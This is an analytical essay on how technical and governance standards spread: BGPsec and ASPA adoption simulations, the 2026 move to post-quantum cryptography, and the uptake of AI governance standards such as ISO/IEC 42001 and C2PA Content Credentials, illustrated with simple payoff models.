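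They simulated this on a map of the Internet from December 2010, with 36,000 networks. About 85% were stubs, meaning networks such as a university's that carry no traffic for others. When a provider adopted, it also gave its stub customers a simplified version that signs their own routes but checks nobody else's. In each round, a provider with customer traffic u adopted if it expected its traffic after adopting, u′, to satisfy

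u′ > (1 + θ)u,

where θ represents the cost of adopting. At θ = 5%, a provider that carried 100 units of traffic would adopt only if it expected more than 105.

The simulation began with ten early adopters, which were five content companies, including Google and Facebook, and five of the largest Tier 1s. Sprint, one of the Tier 1s, could reach a certain stub through either of two providers. The provider that was losing Sprint's traffic adopted first and won that traffic. By the fourth round, its rival had lost so much business that it adopted too. Gill and colleagues counted more than 6,500 such contests in the map, each involving one of the early adopters.

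In the first round, 548 providers adopted the protocol. By the end, 85% of all networks had it and 65% of paths were fully secure. That share of secure paths is far higher than the one calculated for random adopters, because the adopters included the networks in the middle of most paths. Most providers gained traffic only temporarily, since their competitors caught up, but those that never adopted lost 13% of their traffic on average. Providers don't face this kind of pressure to adopt IPv6.

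The result depends heavily on cost. At θ = 50%, even starting with the 200 best-connected providers led only 53% of networks to adopt, and 96% of those were stubs running the simplified version. In the main simulation, a fifth of providers never adopted because they faced no competition for their customers. At least 10% of providers could gain by turning the protocol off for some destinations, if that made traffic arrive over a link that a customer pays for.

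The network engineer Randy Bush objected to the model's assumptions in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (Bush, 2011). He pointed out that the model has every provider prefer routes through paying customers, whereas several Tier 1s had for decades preferred routes through their peers, networks with which they exchange traffic for free. Goldberg (2011) replied, under the same title, that the paper presenting the model was about which strategy to use if the goal is for as many networks as possible to adopt. Gill and colleagues had also said that their model could not predict what would happen in practice. The strategy has never been tested on the Internet, because no such group of large networks has adopted BGPsec.

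### How little partial deployment protects

Two years later, in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) examined how much safer a partly converted Internet would be. They used a map of 39,056 networks from September 2012 and assumed that every network already checked origins. They then modeled an attacker who falsely claimed a direct link to the victim, and measured the share of networks that still sent their traffic to the right place, averaged over all pairs of attacker and victim.

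With origin checking alone, that share was already at least 60%. The attacker has to put the victim's number at the end of the false path, which makes that path one step longer than the one the victim announces, and networks tend to choose shorter paths.

The benefit of adding path checks depends on how operators rank security against money and speed. The shares in the table come from a survey of 100 operators, about three in ten of whom did not answer this question. The last two columns give upper limits for any set of adopters.

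| Rank of security in choosing a route | Operators who would use it | Most networks that could avoid the attack | Most that path checking could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | About 100% | About 40 points |
| Second, after cost | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third, after cost and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

Operators have good reason to rank security low at first. A secure route may run through a provider they have to pay, while an insecure one runs through a customer who pays them. But ranking security low lets an attacker make them drop a secure route by offering a false one that is cheaper or shorter. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack. The network under attack cannot tell that the new route is false, because it looks like any other route from a network without BGPsec.

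Tier 1 providers are the hardest to protect because most networks have to pay to reach them and so prefer almost any other route. When all 13 Tier 1s and their stub customers, about a fifth of the Internet, adopted the standard, the share of networks avoiding an attack on these adopters rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, unless operators ranked security first when choosing routes. When 13 somewhat smaller providers and their stub customers adopted first instead, the share rose by about 1 point. When half of all networks adopted and operators ranked security first, it rose by about 24 points across all destinations.

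In their 2011 proposal, Gill and colleagues asked networks to use security only to break ties, which is the third row of the table, so their strategy might spread the protocol to most of the Internet and still add at most 15 points of protection. They also recommended starting with Tier 1s, which are good at spreading the protocol but gain almost no protection from it early on. Operators could rank security first later, once most networks had adopted the protocol, but someone would have to pay for the protocol until then.

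### What newer measurements add

Furuness and colleagues repeated this kind of simulation in 2025 on a map of the Internet from April 2024. They again assumed that every network checked origins and ranked security third when choosing routes. An attacker who forged a direct link to the victim captured traffic from about 30% of networks, and BGPsec barely reduced that share even when widely adopted. The 2013 finding therefore held up on a newer and larger Internet.

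Furuness and colleagues had better results with a lighter standard, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA). A network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys service from, and other networks use the list to reject paths that could not be genuine. Routers do not have to sign each announcement, and a gap in adoption along the path does not cancel the protection. In the simulations, ASPA helped considerably even when no Tier 1 network adopted it. Two earlier studies had concluded the opposite. Furuness and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to method, because one of those studies covered only about 500 networks and let only the victim publish a list. They also found that once adoption passes about 20%, attackers do better with longer false paths that are consistent with the published lists.

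Starting with a few large organisations looks more promising for signing than it did for BGPsec. In *ru-RPKI-ready*, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) estimated that ten organisations could raise the signed share of the world's address space by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6. Work by China's registry then raised signed coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77% in a few months.

### Which differences predict the outcome?

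The table treats signing and checking separately, because different people pay for them.

| Step | Who pays | Who benefits | What a lone adopter gains | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Website owner | Mostly visitors | Protection for all its visitors | Widespread, after nearly two decades |
| DNSSEC signing | Domain owner | The owner, and users whose resolvers check | Nothing until resolvers check | Below 10% |
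| Signing a route | Address holder | The holder, and people trying to reach it | Nothing until networks check | 60–67% of routes |
| Checking a route | Network operator | The operator, its customers and address holders | Some protection, for routes with signed records | 27% of measuring points |
| BGPsec | Every network on a path | Everyone who uses the path | Nothing | Almost none |

The benefit to a lone adopter explains the two extremes fairly well. A single website can use HTTPS without waiting for others, and HTTPS eventually became normal, while BGPsec needs every network along a path to adopt it and has seen almost no deployment. But HTTPS shows that an immediate benefit is not enough when most of it goes to other people. It became widespread only after the cost fell and browsers gave website owners a reason of their own to adopt it.

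The difference between DNSSEC and RPKI is harder to explain on these grounds. In both, signing is useless unless others check the signatures, yet far more address holders than domain owners have signed. This may be because a few big networks protect many others when they check signatures, because registries can sign routes in bulk, or because HTTPS already deals with part of the danger DNSSEC was meant to remove. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

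The comparison also cannot show whether pressure from a dominant platform would work without cheap tools, or how much a government mandate adds, because HTTPS got all three within a few years and BGPsec has had nothing comparable. ASPA may be a better test, because it is fairly cheap and useful even when only partly deployed, but has no equivalent of the browser warning. Registries began to accept ASPA records in December 2025, and by the following summer Servillo and colleagues counted 1,314.

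## What does the move to post-quantum cryptography show?

HTTPS depends on public-key cryptography, in which each party has a secret key and a matching public one. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the secret key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum to US federal agencies, Vought (2026) wrote that such a machine may appear in the coming decade. The risk starts earlier, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it once the machine exists. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, gives this as one reason for replacing the old algorithms.

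Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses mathematics that cryptographers believe even a quantum computer cannot break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 Guidance After NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Standards* (2024). One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a certificate.

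A secure web connection needs both a key exchange and signatures. NIST published post-quantum standards for both at the same time, and many of the same companies have to install them. Yet post-quantum key exchange is now common, while post-quantum signatures are barely past the trial stage.

### What each upgrade requires

Vought describes how the new hybrid key exchange works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web connections. The browser's first message offers two public keys, one for an older method and one for ML-KEM. If the server supports both methods, it replies to both, and each side computes two secrets and combines them into the key for that connection. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic.

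If the server supports only the older method, both sides use it. Cloudflare's *Automatic key exchange* explains that a wrong first guess about what the other side supports adds one round trip but does not break the connection.

Upgrading signatures involves more organisations. Before a site can use a post-quantum certificate, a certificate authority has to issue one, browser makers have to trust that authority, and browsers need software to check the new signatures. The public logs that record certificates have to handle the new signatures too. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) gives these extra dependencies as one reason signatures are the harder of the two upgrades.

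### How far each has got

Cloudflare measured post-quantum key exchange at under 3% of its visitors' traffic at the start of 2024 and over 60% in February 2026. By December it had reached 73% of the connections people make to Cloudflare's network, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Post-quantum key exchange therefore passed half of Cloudflare's visitor traffic within 18 months of NIST publishing its standards, while IPv6 took 30 years to reach half of Google's users. The comparison slightly overstates how quickly the newer standard was adopted, because Cloudflare had already turned on a draft version in 2022.

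Cloudflare's own servers all support the new key exchange, so the 73% measures browser support. Websites that use Cloudflare usually also have their own server, called the origin, from which Cloudflare fetches pages. Far fewer origin servers support the new key exchange. Red Sift's *Post quantum key establishment ten years later* put the share at about 11% in August 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* put it at 18% in December.

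Even 18% is probably too high for origin servers as a whole, because Cloudflare (2026) scans only origins that can use TLS 1.3, and the new key exchange does not work with earlier versions. Subtracting the 18% from the 73% also does not show how much traffic loses its protection on the way to the origin. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that the 73% is a share of requests and the 18% is a share of servers. If the busiest sites upgraded first, 18% of servers could be handling most of the traffic.

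Post-quantum signatures are hardly used yet. The 73% of connections with the new key exchange still use old certificates. In June, Cloudflare described post-quantum signatures as limited to its own early pilots and did not expect broad support before 2027. It has since finished a trial with Google's Chrome browser, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 su criptografía poscuántica*.

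| | Key exchange | Signatures and certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack it prevents | Reading recorded traffic later | Impersonating a website or forging a software update |
| When the quantum threat begins | Now, with the recording | When a quantum computer exists |
| Data sent per web connection | About 2 KB | About 15 KB if new signatures simply replace old ones |
| Adoption in December 2026 | 73% of people's connections to Cloudflare, 18% of the origins it scans | Trials only on the public web |
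| Deadline for the most sensitive US federal systems | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |

### Does compatibility explain the gap?

The fallback helped key exchange because browser makers could turn on the new method without cutting users off from sites that lacked it. But signatures can fall back too, since a server can hold both an old and a new certificate and send whichever one the browser can check.

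Falling back to older cryptography does more damage with signatures than with key exchange. If two computers both support the new key exchange, someone who only records their traffic will not be able to read it later, even if the rest of the Internet never upgrades. A new certificate does not protect a website in this way on its own, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-style certificate for the same site, and a browser that accepts both kinds would accept the forgery. Browsers cannot reject all old-style certificates while most sites have no other kind. Bob had the same problem with unsigned email in the earlier example. Cloudflare (2026) suggests a partial remedy called "PQ HSTS", which would let a site tell browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates from it.

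Compatibility also doesn't explain why browsers are so far ahead of origin servers. Both use the same key exchange, with the same fallback, against the same threat. However, a handful of companies make most browsers and update them automatically, while each website's owner or hosting company has to update its own server. The two figures count different things, but the gap is probably too wide for that difference to explain all of it.

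The new key exchange has spread more slowly in IPsec, a set of protocols that companies use to link their offices securely over the Internet, than in TLS. Cloudflare reports that equipment makers, lacking a common standard, shipped their own post-quantum methods that did not work with one another, which delayed the move by years. Developers working on TLS settled on a single hybrid method. IPsec traffic is just as easy to record, so urgency can't account for the difference.

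A lack of urgency helps explain why work on post-quantum signatures started late. Until this year, typical forecasts put a code-breaking quantum computer in 2035 or later. Cloudflare reasoned that if such a computer is far off, post-quantum certificates bring extra work and no benefit. An attacker who records a connection now can't later forge a signature to impersonate the website in that past connection.

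The new signatures are also large. One ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes (Cloudflare, *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*), while a common older type takes 64. A typical web connection carries about five signatures and two public keys, which brings the total to 15 KB. Cloudflare and Google are working on a smaller design, the Merkle Tree Certificate. The certificate authority signs a summary of a large batch of certificates, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. This would solve most of the size problem, but browsers and authorities would have to adopt a new kind of certificate as well as a new algorithm.

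The link between Cloudflare and its customers' origin servers provides a test of these explanations. *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*, by Valenta and Guthrie, describes how Cloudflare introduced ML-DSA signatures there in mid-2026, ahead of the public web. The quantum threat is the same on this link as on the public web. But here Cloudflare acts as the client, as a browser would, and already has a relationship with the server's owner, so the two can use a private certificate authority and do without the public logs. Cloudflare can also send many requests over one connection, so the larger signatures matter less.

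So size, the number of parties, or both have held back the public web. This case does not show which of these explanations is right, because both problems are smaller on the origin link. Valenta and Guthrie also do not report how many customers use the feature, so the case shows only that it is available.

Even this simpler upgrade caused problems. Cloudflare had put off updating the cryptographic software behind these connections for four years. The new version checked certificates more strictly and rejected those of a small number of customers, so Cloudflare had to undo the update and patch it.

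Physical devices may take longest to switch. Many use an algorithm built into the hardware to check that software updates are genuine, and the owner may never be able to change it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that buyers of such equipment may later have to replace it at considerable cost. Post-quantum signatures are already urgent for these devices because a router bought in 2027 could still be in use in 2037, and each such purchase adds to the equipment that may need replacing.

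### How the deadlines moved in 2026

US guidance from 2024 would have deprecated the old algorithms by 2030 and disallowed them by 2035. Around the end of March 2026, Google announced a much faster quantum method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. On the same day, the quantum computing company Oratomic estimated that one type of quantum computer could break a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography with only 10,000 qubits, the machine's basic units. Google moved its deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography to 2029, and Cloudflare chose the same year.

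The June executive order set the federal deadlines in the table, and Vought's memorandum gives agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems. The order also calls for rules that would require many federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. Cloudflare thinks this may be the order's most important part, because hospitals and banks buy the same products. With IPv6, though, government purchasing did more to get vendors to add support than to get their other customers to use it. Cloudflare also objects that the order never defines "transition". An agency could claim to have made the transition when its systems support the new algorithms, when they use them by default, or only when it has turned the old ones off.

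On 30 November, Anthropic published research in which one of its AI models found a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which gave organisations a possible reason to wait. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that several cryptographers considered the attack very far from practical. One of them, Daniele Micciancio, noted that an organisation that stopped its migration would be left with older methods, which a quantum computer could break much more easily. Hybrid key exchange also limits the risk of moving early, because the older method still protects the traffic if someone finds a flaw in the new one.

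Two days later the NSA urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move immediately. Its rules already required new purchases for these systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that recent advances in AI did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography now in use. The Free Press Journal reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the NSA's warning reinforced the need for organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster.

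In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet while testing unreleased models. AI models found the weaknesses, which do not involve a quantum attack, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the research of 30 November. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

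This weakens the argument that signatures can wait. An organisation could hope to follow quantum hardware and act when a machine looked close, but advances in mathematics may come without warning. The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether key exchange or signatures are more exposed.

A greater threat makes adoption more valuable, but that value still depends on how many others adopt. In the earlier example of 100 networks, a new threat that doubled the return a network gets from each other adopter would cut critical mass from 31 to 16. The first adopter would still lose 30 a year until others joined.

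Cloudflare's dates fit this pattern. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. The date for its public certificates hardly changed. Zorz (2026) had reported in September that they were scheduled for early 2027, and Cloudflare now aims to be ready by the end of March. There was little time left to cut, but Cloudflare's new certificate authority has also had to apply to four root programs, through which the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to trust. Cloudflare can't set the timetable for those programs.

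Governments have also moved at different speeds. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Britain's target is for large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and complete their migration by 2035. If OpenAI and Anthropic finish on time, they will be about eight years ahead of that 2035 deadline, and will probably still have to accept connections from customers who have not upgraded.

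## Do standards for governing AI spread the way technical protocols do?

A company that installs post-quantum cryptography mainly protects its own data and customers. Under many standards for governing AI, a company instead spends money to reduce harm to other people, such as job applicants whom a biased model would reject. The earlier example of factories on a river suggests that such a standard will not spread just because a few companies adopt it first. How large would a reward or penalty have to be for it to spread?

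### Two companies, two kinds of standard

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to adopt an interoperability standard, such as a protocol that connects AI agents to other software. If both adopt it, each gains 3 (the numbers here are invented). If only one adopts it, that company loses 1, because it has paid to implement a standard the other doesn't use. A company that doesn't adopt it gets 0 either way.

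| | Other company adopts | Other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| This company adopts | 3 | −1 |
| This company does not | 0 | 0 |

Once one company adopts the standard, the other does best to adopt it too, because a payoff of 3 is better than 0. Even if neither has adopted it yet, a company should do so if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to adopt.

Now suppose the standard limits harm, perhaps by requiring tests that catch dangerous behaviour before a model's release. Adopting it costs a company 2. Each adoption is worth 1.5 to each of the two companies, because a scandal at one damages the reputation of both.

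| | Other company adopts | Other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| This company adopts | 1 | −0.5 |
| This company does not | 1.5 | 0 |

A company that adopts the standard spends 2 and gets back only 1.5, so it ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had not adopted, whatever the other company does. Neither adopts, although each would gain 1 if both did. A shared launch date helped websites turn on IPv6, but it would not help here.

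A reward for adopting, or a penalty for not adopting, changes the outcome if it is worth more than 0.5. With a reward of 0.6, a company that adopts gets 1.6 instead of 1.5 if the other adopts, and 0.1 instead of 0 if the other does not, so both adopt. In general, the reward has to exceed the cost of adopting minus the benefit the adopter keeps. If most of the benefit went to the public and the adopter kept only 0.3, the reward would have to exceed 1.7.

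Companies that deal with each other year after year might adopt a standard without a reward for doing so. Suppose each adopts for as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other stops. A company that stays in gets 1 every year, while one that drops out gets 1.5 that year and nothing afterward. Staying in is better for a company that values a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year. But each company must be able to see whether the other is complying. That is easy with a protocol, where a connection either works or fails, and much harder with a rival's internal testing.

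### Why few companies had adopted AI standards

The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described something close to the second table. The interviewees included people who draft standards, people at competing bodies such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who decide whether to adopt them. Roberts and Ziosi chose this mix because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them.

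The interviews centred on fairness standards for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model that learns from text on the Internet can pick up prejudices, and an employer that uses it to screen job applications may favour men. Any company that builds a product on the same model has the same problem.

Interviewees said that few companies had adopted international AI standards, though some were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. They attributed the low uptake to weak incentives and to the number of documents that do much the same job, and several found the choice overwhelming. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks, and government AI safety institutes issue guidance. These bodies work faster than ISO and more closely with the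 developers.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) also describes firms that are unsure which standards to follow, and points to a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. A company that has already decided to reduce bias therefore still has to guess which standard its customers and regulators will recognise. This kind of coordination problem also stalled AM stereo, and here it adds to the weak incentive in the second table.

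Some developers had not joined the drafting either. Interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent from the formal committees, and suggested that it had little reason to learn their procedures. An Internet company has to follow the Internet's protocols for its products to work at all, whereas a chatbot works perfectly well without a fairness standard. (AI agents, which do need common protocols, are a different matter.)

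Fairness may also be unusually hard to standardise. Under a rule of thumb used in the United States, an employer may be discriminating if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that using a standard built on that rule would be illegal in Britain. Most established methods for measuring bias were also designed for systems that sort people into categories, and are hard to apply to a model that writes text. A company might reasonably ignore a fairness standard that does not fit its products. The interviews cannot separate poor fit from weak incentives as a reason for ignoring a standard, and Roberts and Ziosi had no adoption figures to check the interviews against.

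Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies such as ISO handle well-established, or "trailing-edge", problems and write standards for procedures and management that auditors can certify. Faster institutions would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. For example, an ISO standard might require a company to evaluate its models, while MLCommons supplied the benchmarks and kept them up to date.

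They considered leaving standard-setting entirely to the faster institutions, as happened with the Internet, where the IETF displaced ISO. They rejected this because formal bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers, which can help give companies the incentive they lack. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI have formal links to the ISO/IEC committees on AI, but the safety institutes' links looked weak.

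This plan would reduce the overlap between documents but would not by itself supply the missing 0.5. Interviewees looked to legal requirements and certification for that.

### Who pays for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best test so far of whether certification can provide the reward. According to CEPA, a policy research organisation, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. A company can do this without telling anyone, but a certificate lets it show customers that an outsider has checked. The company hires a private certification body to audit it, because ISO does not issue certificates itself.

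ISO/IEC 42001 certificates still seem to be rare. Aventra Group (2026), a technology company that announced its own certification in Malaysia in October, put the number of certified organisations worldwide at fewer than 400. It had an obvious interest in making the group sound exclusive, so the figure may be too low. ISO's annual survey of certificates first covered the standard in its 2025 edition. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), that edition counted 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. If Aventra Group is right, there is about one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 4,000 of those. If the true number were ten times higher, there would still be only one for every 400, although ISO 9001 has been around since 1987.

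The adopters include very large companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later. KPMG (2025) announced that its international organisation had been certified, after its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. AI CERTs, which sells AI training, also lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic as adopters.

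Nearly all of these companies sell AI products or advice to other businesses, as we would expect if customers provide the reward. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the accounting firm BDO, reports that certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally. Those companies have no customers to impress with it. But they may also have less to worry about, because an internal tool usually affects fewer people. The pattern therefore does not prove that customers are the cause.

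### What the certificate shows about a model

The main stage of the audit usually takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Auditors interview staff, watch how the company's procedures work in practice and collect evidence that the procedures meet the standard. The certificate is valid for three years, with shorter audits in the second and third years.

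An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for assessing the risks of its models and that staff follow it. But the resulting certificate doesn't show how often a model makes things up, whether it helps people build weapons, or whether it is safer than a competitor's. A company could follow all its procedures and still release a model that behaves badly.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that developers change their models constantly, so a certificate for a model might lose its value soon after it was issued. This is a good reason to certify the organisation instead, because a less specific certificate lasts longer.

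Customers also need to check what the certificate covers. The one AWS announced in 2024 applied to four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. According to Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance*, the Dubai International Financial Centre's certificate covers an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. Auditors are unlikely to have examined how each company manages AI.

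Two organisations with the same certificate may also have promised different things. The standard has an annex of 38 controls, and each company writes a statement of which ones apply to it and why it left out the rest. Auditors work from this statement, but the exclusions do not appear on the certificate. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) therefore advises buyers to ask for the statement, the certificate number and the date the auditor became accredited for this standard. Tesseract Academy sells this kind of check, but the advice seems sensible.

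The auditor's accreditation date matters because the rules for auditors came late. Companies could buy certificates as soon as ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for auditors, did not appear until July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025). Auditors therefore worked under the general rules alone for 19 months, during which AWS got its first certificate. Tesseract Academy says the gap does not make the early certificates worthless.

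A customer who prefers a certified supplier is rewarding good management procedures. That preference limits harm to other people only if the procedures lead to safer models, and the certificate is not direct evidence that they do.

### Content Credentials need every link in the chain

Content Credentials look much more like a technical protocol. They are signed records attached to an image or video that show where it came from, how it was edited, and whether AI generated it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium, maintains the standard.

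A viewer benefits from the record only if a camera or AI image generator creates it, editing software preserves and updates it, and the platform where someone posts the file keeps and shows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of cameras, 80% of editing software and 30% of platforms do this. Only 19% of edited photographs then reach viewers with their record intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3). Getting every camera maker to take part would raise this to 24%, while getting 80% of platforms to take part would raise it to 51%.

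In practice, too, Content Credentials are most likely to fail at the platforms. In 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, which has a copy of the article, no platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was artificial.

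Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. This test is more lenient than the Post's, because a platform can pass it by reading the credentials and adding its own label, even if it then deletes the original record.

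Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The results were again inconsistent, and even the two best platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, fell short. By then, billions of files carried a machine-readable tag, so the companies that make AI tools had done much more of their share than the platforms.

Part of the trouble is ordinary incompatibility. The IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, looked at why Instagram had recognised some images from Meta's AI while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube had not. Meta marks its images in an IPTC field, which the other three platforms apparently do not read. OpenAI and Google put the equivalent information in C2PA's format. The platforms could fix this fairly easily by reading both formats.

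Platforms probably discard credentials in a format they helped to develop because they do the work of preserving and displaying the record, while their viewers get most of the benefit. Multicast had the same weakness. A platform may even lose a little if people scroll past videos with an AI label. Incompatible formats cannot explain the platforms' behavior, because C2PA's members have already agreed on what to do, and according to the Post they include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok as well as Sony, Nikon and Intel. Content Credentials are therefore an interoperability standard for a camera maker, which needs others to adopt them, and closer to an externality standard for a platform.

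The tests cannot show how much of this is reluctance. Platforms normally convert uploaded files, which strips out attached information unless an engineer has arranged to preserve it, and that work may be a low priority. Either way, a platform has little to gain by hurrying. Legal duties to label AI content, such as the EU's, might change that.

Partial adoption also makes the credentials less informative. If most genuine photographs have no record, a viewer can't judge from a missing record whether a photograph is genuine, which is the same problem Bob had with unsigned email.

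TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, which C2PA (2026) presented as a step towards wider adoption. It may be one, but TikTok was already a C2PA member when Indicator found the labelling patchy, so a committee seat is weak evidence about what users will see.

### Can a governance standard acquire network effects?

The contrast between the two payoff tables may be too sharp, because certificates can become more valuable as they become more common, even if the conduct they certify mostly benefits other people. Faveri and colleagues propose certification and assurance as a "unifying layer" that would connect different countries' rules for AI.

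Shared audits could help standards for governing AI spread the way technical protocols do. Suppose an AI company has 50 business customers, each of which would otherwise send its own risk questionnaire. Each questionnaire costs the company 4 units to answer, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit costs 60. The audit pays for itself once more than 15 customers accept the certificate in place of their questionnaire, and if all 50 accept it, the company saves 200 units on questionnaires. Customers also have more reason to rely on the certificate when many of their suppliers hold one. Aventra Group says its certificate lets clients skip vendor reviews that used to take months, although this is a sales claim.

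Mutual recognition extends the effect across borders. An accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent, and accreditation bodies in different countries agree to accept one another's decisions. DQS, a German certification body, can therefore obtain accreditation from ANAB in the United States and issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that other countries recognise. Each country that joins makes existing certificates more useful. The International Accreditation Forum also runs a database of certificates. Companies can connect it to their purchasing software to check suppliers automatically, according to IAF (2025).

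These mechanisms change the payoffs in different ways. The table starts from the earlier externality standard, in which each company gets nothing if neither adopts it.

| Situation | Both adopt | Adopting alone | Not adopting when the other does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Neither adopts |
| A lone adopter wins new customers worth 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Only one adopts |
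| A lone adopter takes customers worth 0.8 from the other | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both adopt |
| Shared audits cut the cost from 2 to 1.2 once both adopt | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Both adopt or neither does |

If certification brings in new customers only while it is rare, one of two companies gets certified and the other has no reason to follow. Certification spreads more readily when the two compete for the same customers, because the company without a certificate loses business.

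Only the last row includes a network effect, which turns the externality standard into a coordination problem where each company wants to adopt if the other has. But adoption is then hard to start, because a company would go first only if it thought the other was more than 62.5% likely to follow, compared with 25% for the interoperability standard.

Some evidence suggests that supply chains create this kind of pressure for standards in general. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey with 861 responses, in which organisations gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards. Suppliers' obligations to customers and compliance with regulations also helped to justify everyday use. However, the survey was not specifically about AI, and its respondents already use standards, so we can learn little from them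 about why others do not.

Supply-chain pressure may be less effective at spreading standards in AI. In some industries, a dominant buyer can impose a standard on all its suppliers because they depend on it for much of their sales. Roberts and Ziosi, following earlier research, call this the "New Walmart Effect". The market for advanced AI is nearly the reverse, with a few developers selling the same models to customers in every industry. A hospital chain that accounts for a thousandth of a developer's revenue has little power to make that developer adopt a standard.

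This argument fits small vendors such as Aventra Group better than large companies. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Anthropic got certificates, though probably no single customer forced them to. An audit of management procedures is cheap for companies of that size, and requests from many small customers can together give them a good reason to get one. It is much more doubtful that scattered customers could also persuade a developer to accept an expensive requirement, such as delaying a profitable model until it passes a safety test.

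The system for recognising certificates is also new and has gaps. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. Britain's accreditation service followed in November 2025 by accrediting BSI, the national standards body (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). Nine months later, Tesseract Academy searched the service's public register and found no mention of the standard. It also found that the international database cannot list all the certificates from a particular certification body, so a buyer has to know which certificate to look for.

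Work done for one framework is not yet easy to reuse for another either. NIST publishes a guide that matches its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy counted 281 links in the guide and found that none led to the 38 controls that auditors examine. It also found that the guide referred to the final draft of the standard instead of the published version. Most links lead to guidance whose numbering matches the controls, so a company can usually find the corresponding control itself.

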